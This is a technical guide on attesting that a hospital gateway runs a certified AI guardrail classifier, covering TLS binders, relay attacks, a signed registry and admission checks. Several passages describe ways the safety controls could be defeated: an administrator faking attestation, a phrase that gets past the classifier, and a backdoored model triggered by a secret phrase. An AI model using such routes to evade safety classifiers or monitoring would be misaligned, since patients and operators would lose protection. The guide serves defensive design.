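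Which program calculates the binder seems to matter most. A relay attacker is one end of the connection, and so knows all its secrets. If the genuine machine will sign any binder it is given, the attacker can calculate the correct value, whether or not it is secret, and ask for a signature. Either kind of binder works only if measured software on the genuine machine calculates it from that machine's own connection. Sheffer and colleagues describe how a compromised host could run TLS outside the TEE and use the TEE to sign, and they require the TEE to check the binder against the key it holds.

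A secret from the completed handshake has one clear advantage over the public binder, which stops at ServerHello, because the secret also depends on the server's settings, certificate and Finished message.

Sending evidence during the handshake also has practical advantages. Each end knows the other's identity and software as soon as the connection opens. The TLS library does the work, and more people examine it than any single application. Existing applications need at most new configuration. Sardar and colleagues reply that most services must repeat attestation during a long connection anyway, so they need a post-handshake method and may as well use it from the start.

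The IETF has not endorsed the critical draft. Sardar is also the lead author of the rival draft on evidence after the handshake. The critical draft quotes Germany's Federal Office for Information Security in support, but the quotation is about digital sovereignty and does not mention binders. The ProVerif findings are stronger, because a peer-reviewed conference accepted the paper and the models are public. Several vendors also confirmed the flaws in their own products. The two camps are less separate than the tone suggests, since four of the in-handshake draft's five authors also co-wrote the rival one.

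### TLSLatch and endpoint substitution

Gu and colleagues built a system, TLSLatch, whose binder also has no secret in it. It covers the public key share that the server generates for each connection:

b = H(server role, key exchange group, Y)

Here Y is the server's key share. TLSLatch needs no changes to the application, the TLS library or the certificates. On the server, a small observer program watches network traffic and records each key share with the local connection that sent it. When a client asks for evidence, the observer checks that the connection is still active before it requests a report. It does not accept key shares supplied by the caller, so a caller cannot obtain a signed report for a key share of its choice.

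A second program on the client lets ClientHello through and holds back everything the client sends afterwards. It compares the server's evidence with the key share in its own handshake. If they match, it releases the held messages and drops out of the data path; otherwise, it discards the messages.

The researchers tested TLSLatch on a server with a Chinese Hygon processor. A 1 KB request took 6.09 milliseconds from a Linux client, 13.04 from Windows and 10.53 from a Mac, which was 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds longer than plain TLS. For a 64 MB transfer, TLSLatch added at most 4.6 per cent to the time. TLS+RA, an earlier design that mixes the shared secret into the evidence, took 6.10 milliseconds for the small request on Linux, so leaving out the secret saved almost no time. Unlike TLSLatch, however, TLS+RA requires a modified TLS library.

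Producing the report takes about 3.4 milliseconds, which limits a busy server. With 64 simultaneous connections, TLSLatch handled 271 requests a second. A batch mode, in which one report covers several connections, reached 2,894, or 94 per cent of the speed of plain TLS. In batch mode, however, the client sends its data before the check. With one report every five seconds, the oldest connection in each batch waited an average of 4.4 to 4.7 seconds for its result, which is too late for a service that must keep uncertified machines out.

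The paper also sets out two ways in which an attacker could put a substitute in place of the genuine endpoint:

- **Using a live machine that passes.** The attacker has the service's certificate key and access to a protected machine that the client's policy accepts. That machine produces the evidence, and the attacker arranges to read the data.
- **Copying the protected secret.** The attacker has the certificate key and a copy of the secret that the evidence vouches for, and can then use ordinary hardware.

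The designs differ most on the copying route. In many older designs, the evidence covers the same key as the certificate, so anyone who steals that key needs nothing else. In TLSLatch and TLS+RA, the corresponding secret is a temporary key that exists for one connection, so stealing the certificate key is not enough. Gu and colleagues give a written proof of this for TLSLatch. It assumes that the observer reports honestly, that the temporary key never leaves the protected machine, and that nobody resumes a session or sends early data.

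No binder prevents an attack through a live machine, because the evidence does come from the machine at the end of the connection. The verifier's rules therefore have to exclude machines that would let an attacker read the data.

### The November 2026 draft

The fullest published recipe for evidence after the handshake is the fifth revision of Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, dated 2 November 2026. For the hospital gateway, it would work as follows. The service and the gateway complete the mutual TLS handshake as usual. The service then sends an authenticator request, which contains a fresh value called the context, and the context includes the verifier's nonce. Both ends calculate:

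E = TLS-Exporter("EXPORTER-cmw-attestation", context, 32)

binder = H(public key ‖ E)

TLS-Exporter derives 32 bytes from the connection's exporter secret. The public key comes from the certificate in the gateway's reply, and H is the hash function that the connection already uses. The gateway puts the binder into its evidence in place of a nonce, because E already includes the verifier's nonce. It then attaches the evidence to its Certificate message, signs and replies.

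The receiving side then makes four checks:

| Check | What it would catch |
|---|---|
| The evidence signature leads to a trusted authority, usually the hardware maker | A report signed with an invented key |
| The binder in the evidence equals the one the service calculated | A report from another connection or an earlier request |
| The evidence contains the hash of the public key in the certificate | A genuine report combined with somebody else's TLS key |
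| The evidence meets the service's policy | A genuine machine with an uncertified classifier |

Sardar and colleagues forbid using the evidence as a substitute for the ordinary certificate checks. This matters because an early proposal along these lines appeared to Sardar to allow both diversion attacks, though he had not formally analysed it at the time.

The draft also bans session tickets and early data on these connections. A resumed connection has a new exporter secret, so evidence made just before the interruption would no longer match, and the application could not tell this harmless failure from an attack. The hosting company already has good reasons to turn both features off. Neither side may send application data to a machine it has not yet attested. The service can repeat the check every 15 minutes without disconnecting the wards by sending a new request with a new context on the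 same connection.

Size limits would cause trouble in practice. The evidence has to contain both the binder and the hash of the public key. With SHA-256 they take 64 bytes, which exactly fills the free field in an AMD or Intel report. With SHA-384 they take 96 bytes, too large for the field, so the simplest solution is to allow only TLS cipher suites that use SHA-256. A TPM quote has room for only one hash, so the company would have to define how to combine the two values. The extension that carries the evidence holds at most 65,535 bytes. If each event log entry took 100 bytes, about 650 entries would fill it, and a Linux machine that logs every program it starts can exceed that.

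The draft also makes a passport useless as a fallback when the verifier is down. The service has to find the connection's binder in the verifier's signed result, so the gateway needs a new result for every connection. Sheffer and colleagues do allow a machine to reuse a cached result for many handshakes, but elsewhere in their draft the receiver compares the binder with the one in the signed result, and a cached result cannot contain the binder of a later connection. A hosting company that wants to keep the hospital running through a verifier outage has to accept a result that names the gateway's public key but not the connection. That should be a deliberate exception with a short time limit.

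The design is not yet a standard. At the SEAT meeting in March 2026, Sardar and Reddy (listed on their slides as Usama and Tiru, 2026) asked the group to consider adopting it and planned corrections to RFC 9261. In July, *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026) compared the three approaches and collected participants' opinions to build consensus. On 2 November the IETF still listed the exported-authenticator draft as an individual submission, on the agenda for the group's meeting at IETF 127 that month. Engineers who plan to build on it should check whether the group has since adopted it and expect the details to change. The formal analysis of post-handshake evidence is also unfinished.

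### When the client has to attest

The published ProVerif models cover a server that proves itself to a client. The IETF's SEAT minutes from November 2025 record that scope, and the critical draft makes no claims about other configurations. Sardar wrote in 2025 that he did not know whether the diversion attacks apply to devices outside confidential computing. In the hospital, the gateway is the client and has to prove itself to the server. Both IETF drafts allow this, but conclusions about the reversed roles rest on informal reasoning, not a formal result.

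A server that attests during the handshake sends its evidence before it knows who the client is. The gateway, as the client, sends its certificate only after it has checked the service, so its evidence would not reach an impostor. One of the main arguments for attesting after the handshake is that it keeps evidence from strangers, but that argument is weak here.

The order of messages also weakens the objection that evidence sent during the handshake cannot include a shared secret. Both sides can derive the exporter secret once the server has sent its Finished message, and the gateway, as the client, sends its certificate after that. A client could therefore include the secret in its evidence without an extra exchange. The draft by Sheffer and colleagues does not do this, because it uses one public starting value for both directions. Repeating attestation is also easier for a client, because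 TLS 1.3 already lets a server request the client's certificate again.

In the published attacks, an outsider has to steal a key from a protected machine, but the hospital's administrator already controls the genuine gateway and doesn't need to steal anything. With full rights on an ordinary Linux gateway, the administrator can have the TPM sign a handshake with the device key and produce a quote over any value, including a binder that the laptop has calculated for its own connection. The certificate, hashes, public key and binder would all pass. In the terms of Gu and colleagues, this is the route through a live machine.

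Sardar and colleagues list the conditions that would prevent this in the November draft. The TLS software must be among the measured components, the key must never leave the protected environment, and nobody may be able to generate evidence except through signed code. A gateway that runs its classifier and TLS software inside an Intel TDX virtual machine, with no administrator login, can meet these conditions. Its software calculates binders only for its own connections. The administrator can still send questions through the gateway from a laptop, but those questions pass through the classifier, as the hosting company wanted.

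On a gateway with only a TPM, the vendor can come closer by restricting who may use the chip. Sasaki and colleagues do this in their prototype, which attests an application that runs outside the TEE. They allow only one background program to request quotes, enforce this with the access controls of SELinux (a Linux security module), and measure the SELinux policy file so that a verifier would notice a change. This protection assumes that nobody can alter the kernel after boot, which is reasonable against an outsider but harder to guarantee against an administrator with months of access to the machine. The hosting company should therefore treat a binder from a TPM-only gateway as protection only against outsiders and careless copying, and require a TEE wherever it expects the hospital itself to cheat.

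Client attestation also puts the heaviest work, producing reports, on the gateways. If all 10,000 reconnected after an outage, each would produce one report, and a single processor core could verify them all in about 2.4 seconds at the 0.243 milliseconds per report that Gu and colleagues measured. If the service had to attest to each gateway instead, at 271 connections a second, reconnecting them all would take 37 seconds.

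## Building the registry of certified software

A verifier needs the registry, the signed list of certified versions, to determine whether the gateway's software is acceptable. Tracing the hashes in the gateway's evidence to a genuine chip does not establish this. No standard specifies what such a list must contain for an AI classifier. The entry below takes fields from registries of other products and adds those the hospital's gateway needs.

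### What an entry contains

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and revision | 0042, revision 3 | Puts successive statements about one version in order |
| Component and vendor | Guardrail classifier, with the vendor's name | Tells people whom to contact |
| Version | 4.2 | Lets people refer to it (the verifier uses the digests) |
| Digests | SHA-256 of the program, weights, prompts and policy file, with the block size for the weights | The values the verifier compares with the evidence |
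| Source and build | Hashes of the source code and build instructions | Lets somebody else rebuild the program |
| Certifier | Name and key identifier | Shows who vouches for the software |
| Scope | Dosing and self-harm messages in English and German, with policy file 7 | Limits what the certifier vouches for |
| Test report | Hash and location | Lets a reader check that a report is the right one |
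| Hardware | Gateways with Intel TDX, and a minimum firmware security version | Excludes machines the certifier did not consider |
| Status | Certified, deprecated or withdrawn, with a reason | Tells the verifier how to treat a match |
| Dates | Issue, last change of status, end of acceptance | Lets the verifier apply a planned withdrawal on time |
| Signatures | Certifier and vendor | Prevents anyone else from altering the entry |

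People are most likely to leave the scope field vague. The certified platforms in Matter, an industry standard for smart-home devices, are a useful precedent. Other companies build products on these platforms, and according to Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter Compliant Platform and Derived Matter Product (DMP)*, a platform's documentation defines the hardware families or boards and the software versions that it supports. A classifier's registry entry needs to state the same limits, plus the languages and types of harm it covers. Otherwise a hospital in Lyon could rely on a certificate based only on English test messages.

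The verifier accepts a certified version, accepts a deprecated version until the date in its entry, and refuses a withdrawn version. The hospital should update a deprecated version before that date. Withdrawn entries should stay in the registry so that the verifier can distinguish a version with a known flaw from one that was never registered, such as an administrator's own build. It would refuse both, but the hospital needs to install an update in the first case and start an investigation in the second.

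### From source code to a published entry

An entry is only as good as the process behind it. For the classifier, the process could run as follows:

1. The vendor freezes the source code and records the exact version of every library it uses.
2. The vendor builds the program and writes down the compiler version and all the build settings.
3. The certifier rebuilds the program on its own machines and compares the hashes.
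4. The certifier tests the program together with the weights, prompts and policy file whose digests will go into the entry.
5. The certifier fills in the scope and status and signs the entry. The vendor adds its own signature.
6. The vendor submits the entry to a public log and receives a signed receipt.
7. The verifier downloads the entry with its receipt and checks both before it uses the digests.

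Step 3, a reproducible build, protects against an attacker who breaks into the vendor's build server and inserts code that never appears in the source. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud et al., RFC 9943) lists a poisoned compiler, a tampered build cache and falsified test results among the attacks on a software supply chain. If the certifier gets the same hash on separate machines, the attacker would have had to poison the vendor's and the certifier's machines in the same way.

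Two builds of the same source code often differ even when nobody has tampered with them, because compilers may write the current time or a folder name into the program, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers have to keep the time, folder names and file order the same in every build before the hashes will match.

Step 3 doesn't work for the weights. GPUs add up numbers in a slightly different order on each training run, so rounding differs and a second run gives different weights. The certifier can usually repeat a later conversion, such as shrinking the weights from 16 bits to 4, if the vendor keeps the software and settings fixed. For the training itself, the certifier has to rely on the vendor's account and on tests of the finished file, which might not reveal a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase.

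### The public log

In step 6 the vendor uses a transparency service, as described in RFC 9943, which keeps signed statements in an append-only log. Readers can detect if anyone alters, deletes or reorders a statement. The architecture is called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). It generalises Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs in which CAs record website certificates.

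Most such logs use a Merkle tree, a structure in which the log hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. That value, the root, depends on every entry. To show that an entry is in the log, the service supplies only the hashes on the path to the root. In an example from Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, the log holds eight statements and the receipt is for the last one, number 7 when counting from 0. Leaving out some prefix bytes, the reader calculates:

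root = H(A ‖ H(B ‖ H(C ‖ e₇)))

Here e₇ is the hash of the entry, C is the hash of entry 6, B covers entries 4 and 5, and A covers entries 0 to 3. If the result equals the root that the service signed, the entry is in the log. The proof contains three hashes for a log of eight entries and 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, for a log of about a million. The verifier can check it without contacting the log.

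The service also applies a registration policy, which sets who may submit statements and what the service checks before registering them. RFC 9943 requires the service to record this policy in the log, so an auditor can later repeat the checks under the rules in force at the time. For classifiers, the policy could require a signature from an approved certifier, a digest for each file and the hash of a test report.

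The test report should often stay out of the log, because it may list phrases that get past the classifier. RFC 9943 allows an issuer to sign the hash of a document that is too large or too sensitive to send. The hosting company can then obtain the report privately and check it against the hash the certifier logged.

A receipt proves that an issuer made a statement, but the statement may be false, and the receipt remains valid even after the certifier changes its mind. An issuer that learns of a change is supposed to register a new statement under the same issuer and subject, so the verifier needs the latest statement about version 4.2. A receipt for an old "certified" entry cannot show that no "withdrawn" entry followed it. Log order may not identify the latest statement either, because unless the policy guarantees otherwise, a service may register statements in a different order from the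 one in which their issuers signed them. The revision number in the entry shows which statement is later.

### Formats for entries and their present status

Several formats already cover parts of the job:

| Format | What it holds | Who signs | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRIM | Reference values and certification data | The author, and optionally others | IETF draft, in last call in its working group |
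| NVIDIA's reference manifests | Expected measurements of GPU drivers and firmware | NVIDIA | In use, for NVIDIA's own products |
| SCITT | Any signed statement about a product, with a log receipt | The issuer and the log | RFC 9943 published in June 2026, companion documents unfinished |
| Sigstore | A signature on a file, the signer's identity and a log entry | The software's publisher | A public service since 2022 |

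CoRIM is the best fit for the registry entry. The draft *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026; revision 12, 1 November) defines a CoRIM as a signed file containing an identifier, an optional validity period and one or more "tags" that describe hardware or software. Reference values in a tag list the measurements that a component may report. Endorsements add facts that the device can't measure about itself, such as a certification.

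An endorsement can be conditional, which suits a classifier well. The certifier can write a rule that applies only if the evidence contains the program, weights and policy digests from the same registry entry. When the rule applies, the verifier adds the claim "certified" under the certifier's name. If the hospital has swapped the policy file, the condition fails and the verifier adds nothing.

CoRIM also has fields for a minimum firmware security version and for a "replaces" link. The verifier must disregard a tag that a newer one replaces. The link is for correcting a mistake in a tag, such as a mistyped digest, so it should not also be used to withdraw software.

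An engineer who adopts CoRIM today has to write a profile, because the draft leaves each industry to write one that fixes the optional parts, and none seems to exist for guardrail classifiers. The profile has to specify at least how the manifest represents verification keys and how it links them to the device. The open-source implementation, Veraison, also needs work, since it is labelled alpha and follows revision 6 of the draft, six revisions behind the current one.

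The hosting company can use NVIDIA's manifests as they are and should not copy their values into its own registry, because NVIDIA will learn of a firmware flaw first.

Sigstore lets a publisher sign software without keeping a long-lived signing key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, and the signing software discards the key after use. A log entry shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. This works well for the vendor's files, but Sigstore has no field for a certifier's scope or a withdrawn status, so it can supply a signature for the registry but cannot serve as the registry.

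SCITT's base document is finished, but its companion documents are not. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the IETF working group's document list, shows the programming interface in the RFC Editor's queue. One receipt format goes to the IETF's steering group on 17 December 2026, and the working group added a draft of another on 21 November. The list also has 39 related drafts, many of them about records of what AI agents have done. One eight-page individual draft of 2 November, which the IETF has not adopted, covers the release of model weights and their attested activation on fleets of devices, a problem close to the hospital's.

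### 360 combined digests or 18 separate ones

The event log gives the verifier a separate hash for each component, so the registry can store one digest per component version instead of one for every possible combination of versions. With four versions of the firmware, three of the kernel, five of the classifier (program and weights together) and six of the policy file, the registry needs 4 + 3 + 5 + 6 = 18 digests instead of 4 × 3 × 5 × 6 = 360.

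A new firmware version adds 3 × 5 × 6 = 90 combined digests but only one separate digest. Withdrawing a classifier version means finding and cancelling 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 combined digests, and if one is missed, a device running the withdrawn version could still pass attestation.

However, the short list accepts all 360 combinations, including those that nobody has tested. Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues make this explicit for one of CoRIM's structures, in which a manifest lists several acceptable digests for each register. Any combination of one listed digest per register is then accepted.

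If the certifier tested each of the five classifier versions with only two policy files, it examined 10 of the 30 possible pairs. The 18 digests would admit 4 × 3 × 30 = 360 machines, of which 240 run an untested pair. The better design lists firmware and kernels separately and gives each tested pair one entry:

4 + 3 + 10 = 17 entries, which accept 4 × 3 × 10 = 120 combinations.

This takes one entry fewer than the naive list and admits no untested pair. It relies on the classifier behaving the same on every firmware and kernel. Ordinary programs usually do, but a changed GPU driver can shift a model's scores slightly, so the certifier should rerun a sample of the tests when the driver changes.

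### Registries that run today

Matter has the closest working model of such a registry. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Distributed Compliance Ledger (DCL)* describes a blockchain that the alliance's members own and run. Approved vendor accounts write the product data. The alliance's certification centre writes the certification status only after the vendor has listed the model and its version, and only if the data match the certification file. Anyone can read the ledger.

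This division of labour would suit the classifier registry because the vendor knows which files it shipped and the certifier knows what it tested. Neither should be able to write the other's fields. Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter Distributed Compliance Ledger* adds that test houses can update a device's test status.

Nordic Semiconductor warns device makers that smart-home systems may refuse to add a device to a household's network if it is not listed in the ledger. The ledger's record for a software version can include firmware digests and the address of the update file, but the vendor has to store the file itself, according to the chip maker Espressif. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's web page for the live ledger lists certified, revoked and provisional models by vendor, product and software version.

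A light bulb that joins a home network through Matter proves that a certified manufacturer made it, but unlike the hospital's scheme, Matter does not require the bulb to send a measurement of the firmware it is running. The digests in Matter's ledger are mainly useful for checking updates.

The Open Compute Project's SAFE programme covers firmware in data centres. An approved review firm examines the firmware's source code and signs a short report containing the firmware's hash and a list of the problems that remain. A buyer can compare this hash with the one a device reports. SAFE does not award a pass or fail, so the buyer has to decide whether the remaining problems matter.

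NIST and Canada's cyber security centre run a much older list of validated cryptographic modules. Accredited laboratories test each module, and its public certificate names the module's version and the systems it was tested on. Certificates are active, historical or revoked. A historical module is much like a deprecated classifier, in that US agencies should not buy it for new systems but may keep it in old ones after weighing the risk. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date when certificates under its older standard, FIPS 140-2, would become historical.

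| | Matter ledger | OCP SAFE | NIST modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the product | Test laboratories | Approved review firms | Accredited laboratories |
| What they examine | Conformity with the Matter standard | Firmware source code | Cryptography and its protection |
| How a reader matches a device | Vendor, product and version numbers; firmware digests where listed | Firmware hash | Module name and version |
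| Can the entry lapse? | Yes, by revocation | No, but a new version needs a new review | Yes, by age or revocation |

These lists are useful because an AI registry could copy how they work without inventing much, but the hosting company could not use them to check whether a classifier blocks dangerous advice.

### What EU law requires

No official registry of AI safety components appears to exist, in the EU or elsewhere. The closest legal equivalent is the EU database for high-risk AI systems under Article 71 of the AI Act. Article 49 requires providers to register systems intended for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. A classifier that is high-risk because it is part of a medical device falls under a different part of the Act and does not need to be registered.

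Annex III lists safety components used in managing critical infrastructure such as water, gas and electricity. Under Article 49, these go in national registers instead of the EU database. In either case, registrants must provide details such as the trade name, intended purpose, market status and the number of any certificate. They do not have to provide a hash, so a verifier could not use the database to recognise running software.

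The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closer to attestation. A machine must identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and be able to provide that information at any time in an easily accessible form. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software. For five years after each upload, the manufacturer must keep available a log of the safety software versions installed after the sale.

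The regulation does not require the machine to sign this information or anyone to compare it with a list, so showing a version number on a screen might be enough to comply. It also doesn't cover a hospital gateway, which isn't machinery. It matters more to manufacturers of robots whose safety systems use AI, who could use the same measurements to meet the identification duty and supply a verifier.

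### Updating without locking out the hospitals

To replace version 4.2 with 4.3 across 10,000 gateways, the company must publish the new entry, start accepting both versions, update the gateways, and withdraw the old version, in that order.

| Day | Action | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Publish the new entry | Certified | Certified |
| 1 | Confirm that every verifier has loaded it, then update 100 gateways | Certified | Certified |
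| 3 to 12 | Update the other 9,900, about 1,000 a day | Deprecated | Certified |
| 13 to 29 | Deal with the gateways that failed or were switched off | Deprecated | Certified |
| 30 | Withdraw the old version | Withdrawn | Certified |

If the vendor updates the gateways before the verifiers have the new entry, every updated gateway reports an unknown hash and the wards lose access to the model. Withdrawing 4.2 on day 5 would likewise cut off wards that rely on the roughly 7,000 gateways still waiting for the update. The deprecated entry should include the end date from the start, so that a hospital that prefers the old, laxer classifier can't postpone the update indefinitely.

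A new version usually includes several files, and a verifier that has the new program's digest but not yet the new weights' digest will refuse a correct gateway. CoRIM solves this with a tag list. The verifier activates all the tags on the list together. If any tag is missing, it rejects the whole list and keeps using the old one.

In an emergency, the certifier must choose between withdrawing a version immediately and giving the vendor time to update it. Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that gets past version 4.2, and the vendor needs 12 hours to update the fleet. Immediate withdrawal would cut off all 10,000 gateways, while waiting would leave the weakness open for half a day. A 24-hour deadline is sensible in this case because few nurses or patients will ever type the phrase. If the certifier discovers that someone planted a backdoor in version 4.2, it should withdraw the version at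 once, even if hospitals object.

### Attacks on the registry

The easiest way to attack the registry is to use an old copy of it. An attacker who can block or replace the verifier's downloads can keep the verifier on last month's list, which still shows version 4.2 as certified and has only valid signatures.

The registry can defend against this rollback by numbering its lists and giving each a short lifetime. For example, it could sign a new list every hour and set it to expire six hours later. The verifier stores the highest number it has accepted and refuses any lower one, so an attacker who blocks all updates can keep it on an old list for six hours at most. The CoRIM draft requires an expiry date on tag lists but lets the issuer choose it. A very short lifetime is risky because a registry outage that outlasts it stops every verifier.

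A dishonest registry, or one under pressure from a government, could show different lists to different readers. For example, auditors might see only the genuine classifier while one hospital's verifier also receives an entry for an altered version. RFC 9943 requires a log to show everyone the same sequence of entries, but an operator who holds the log's signing key can break this rule by signing two different roots. Readers can detect this only by comparing the roots they receive. The hosting company should therefore exchange roots with the certifier and a few other readers, and require receipts from two separately managed logs.

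Matter reduces the same risk by spreading the ledger over nodes that different member companies run. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Distributed Compliance Ledger* states that a consensus protocol ensures majority approval. This protects against one dishonest node but helps less if most members share an interest, as they might in a registry that classifier vendors run for themselves.

The worst case is a thief with the certifier's key, who can sign an entry for a classifier that approves every message. A log does not stop this, but it leaves the forged entry in public, where the certifier can find it if it checks the log for entries under its own name. Three rules would make the theft less useful:

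- **Two signatures.** The verifier requires both the certifier's and the vendor's signature. CoRIM supports several signers on one manifest.
- **A waiting period.** The verifier ignores a new entry until it has been in the log for 24 hours. A certifier that checks the log every hour then has about 23 hours to object.
- **An exception for emergencies.** The hosting company can waive the wait with a third signature, since an urgent fix would otherwise sit in the log for a day.

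Matter applies a similar rule to the root certificates for device makers. One trustee proposes a certificate and other trustees have to approve it, so a single stolen trustee key is not enough to add one. For certificates further down the chain, according to Espressif, the ledger points to each authority's list of revoked certificates, which gives a reason such as "key compromise".

The log also helps after a certifier's key is stolen. The certifier announces when it lost control of the key, and the verifier keeps the entries logged before then and drops the later ones. The thief can put a false date in a forged entry but can't change the time at which the log received it. RFC 9943 doesn't specify the details of revocation. If the log's own key is stolen, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues allow the service to return to its state before the theft and issue new receipts under a new key.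 The certifiers would have to resubmit everything registered since then, including any withdrawals. Until they did, a classifier withdrawn in that period would count as certified again.

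## Deciding whether a device passes

The hosting company must now decide whether to accept the device, using the device's certificate and the report bound to the connection, which it checks against the registry. It also needs to give a reason for each refusal, because a hospital that sees only "access denied" can't tell whether to install an update, pay an invoice or look for an intruder.

### Ten checks in order

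No published standard appears to set out the whole decision. The procedure below puts the necessary checks in one order, and the names of the refusal reasons are only examples.

1. **Device certificate.** The gateway completes a full handshake. Its certificate leads to the company's device CA, has not expired and matches exactly one device record. Refusal: `unknown-device`.
2. **Evidence signature.** The signature is valid, and the key that made it leads to a chip maker the company trusts and is the attestation key in the device record. Refusal: `untrusted-evidence`.
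3. **Revocation.** Nobody has cancelled the device certificate, the attestation key or the chip maker's certificates above it. Refusal: `revoked`.
4. **Freshness.** The report answers a request that the company sent within the last 60 seconds and has not already accepted an answer to. Refusal: `stale-evidence`.
5. **Binder.** The binder in the report matches this connection. Refusal: `wrong-connection`.
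6. **Debug state.** Every part of the machine reports at least "disabled since boot". Refusal: `debug-enabled`.
7. **Firmware version.** Every chip's security version is at or above the minimum. Refusal: `firmware-too-old`.
8. **Digests.** The event log reproduces the signed register value. The registry lists the firmware and kernel, and has one entry for this combination of program, weights, prompts and policy file. Refusal: `unknown-software`.
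9. **Certification status.** The entry is certified, or deprecated with an end date still in the future. Refusal: `version-withdrawn`.
10. **Licence.** A current licence covers this device and this version. Refusal: `no-licence`, `licence-expired` or `no-free-seat`.

The company should stop at the first failure in steps 1 to 5, because it can't rely on a report's claims until it knows that the report is genuine and describes this machine. It can run all of steps 6 to 10 and return every failure together, so that a hospital with old firmware and a withdrawn classifier can fix both in one visit to the machine room. The licence check comes last so that a gateway that fails another check does not take up a seat.

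Failures at steps 4 and 5 are hard to tell apart under the November draft on exported authenticators, which mixes the nonce into the binder. A replayed report and a relayed one both show up as a wrong binder. The company can separate them by keeping the binders it calculated over the past day. If a wrong binder matches one from an earlier request, the report is a replay. With 10,000 gateways that each attest every 15 minutes, this means storing 960,000 values of 32 bytes each, or about 31 MB.

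### Reading the verifier's result

The verifier does most of steps 2 to 9. The model service does steps 1 and 10 from its own records, and step 5 because only the two ends of a connection can calculate the binder. If another firm runs the verifier, it never needs to know which hospitals have paid.

The verifier needs a common way to report its findings. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, IETF draft, May 2026) defines a small set of claims about an attester, each with a value in one of four tiers. The last column below applies the tiers to the hospital.

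| Tier | Standard values | Meaning | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | The verifier supports this aspect of the device | Admits the gateway |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | The verifier has a reservation | Admits a deprecated version until its end date and tells the hospital |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | The device is explicitly untrustworthy in this respect | Refuses |
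| None | 0, 1 and −1 | The verifier draws no conclusion | Refuses, except in an outage |

The value −1 means that the verifier itself malfunctioned, which is no evidence against the gateway. It needs its own reason code, such as `could-not-check`, so that hospital staff don't look for a fault in a working gateway.

A companion draft, *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026), packs these claims into a signed message. It requires the overall status to be no better than the worst individual claim, but a missing claim does not lower the status. In one of its examples, the workload on an Arm device has the overall status "affirming" although the verifier made no claim about its software, perhaps because it had no reference values for it. The draft leaves it to the receiving service to complete such an appraisal. If the model service read only the overall status, it would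 admit any program on genuine hardware, so it must specifically require an affirming value for the software.

The company also has to choose how much to tell a device it refuses. Voit and colleagues recommend returning reasons, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers can learn from reference values and appraisal policies, and can infer facts about a device from how others respond to it. A reasonable compromise is to return only the standard TLS error when step 1 fails, since anyone on the internet could be asking, and to give an enrolled gateway the short reason. Details such as the exact minimum firmware version would go to the hospital's named contact.

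### The licence record

A licence record states which devices or customer may run which versions, and until when. There seems to be no standard format, so the vendor and hosting company have to agree on the fields.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Licence number and revision | L-2207, revision 2 | Puts renewals and corrections in order |
| Holder | The hospital | Tells the vendor whom to bill and whom to warn |
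| Component and versions | Guardrail classifier, 4.2 and later | Covers updates without a new contract |
| Seats | 2 | Limits the number of devices |
| Devices | Hashes of two public device keys | Shows which machines hold the seats |
| Term | 1 January to 31 December | Sets the end date |
| Grace period | 14 days | Gives the hospital time to renew |
| Signature | The vendor's | Stops anyone else from adding seats |

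A valid signature on software does not show that its licence is acceptable. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a server cluster that reads a model's bill of materials on arrival and refuses a correctly signed model because of its licence. Licensing and certification are also separate checks. The example licence still covers version 4.2 after the certifier withdraws that version, but step 9 refuses the gateway.

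Tying the licence to the serial number would be a mistake, because cloning the disk copies the serial number. Tying it to the software hash would be worse, because every copy of version 4.3 has the same hash. If one hospital paid for a licence tied to that hash, all 10,000 gateways would qualify, along with any pirated copies. The licence would also stop working at the next update.

A clone does not get the device key, so it must either create its own key, which is not in the licence record, or relay its requests to the original chip. Binders and TEEs are designed to prevent such relaying.

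Because the licence is tied to the device key, a monthly renewal that gives a gateway a new key must also update the licence record. Once the TPM test has shown that the new key is in the same chip, the company must put the key's hash in the record at the same time as the renewal. Otherwise the gateway loses its licence on day 20. When the hospital replaces a broken gateway, the company should cancel the old key before it moves the seat, because some gateways reported as broken would otherwise go on working at another site.

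Some vendors may prefer floating seats, which any of the hospital's enrolled gateways can use while it is connected. The company then has to keep a single count of connections. If the model service runs in three regions that each keep their own count, a hospital with two seats can connect six gateways. A gateway that loses power cannot release its seat, so the seat should lapse when the gateway's last attestation result expires.

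### Three gateways

Suppose the hospital has two seats, for the gateways in its main building and its emergency department. It has also bought a third gateway for a new outpatient clinic, and the company has enrolled that gateway. All three connect the day after the certifier withdraws version 4.2.

| Step | Main building | Outpatient clinic | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5: genuine report from this machine | Pass | Pass | Pass |
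| 6 and 7: debug state and firmware | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 8: digests | Match version 4.3 | Match version 4.3 | Match version 4.2 |
| 9: certification status | Certified | Certified | Withdrawn |
| 10: licence | Holds a seat | Both seats taken | Holds a seat |
| Decision | Admit | Refuse: `no-free-seat` | Refuse: `version-withdrawn` |

The clinic's gateway runs the same files as the one in the main building, so a software check could not tell them apart. The hospital buys a third seat, the vendor adds the hash of the clinic's device key to the record, and the gateway passes on its next attempt without any change to the machine.

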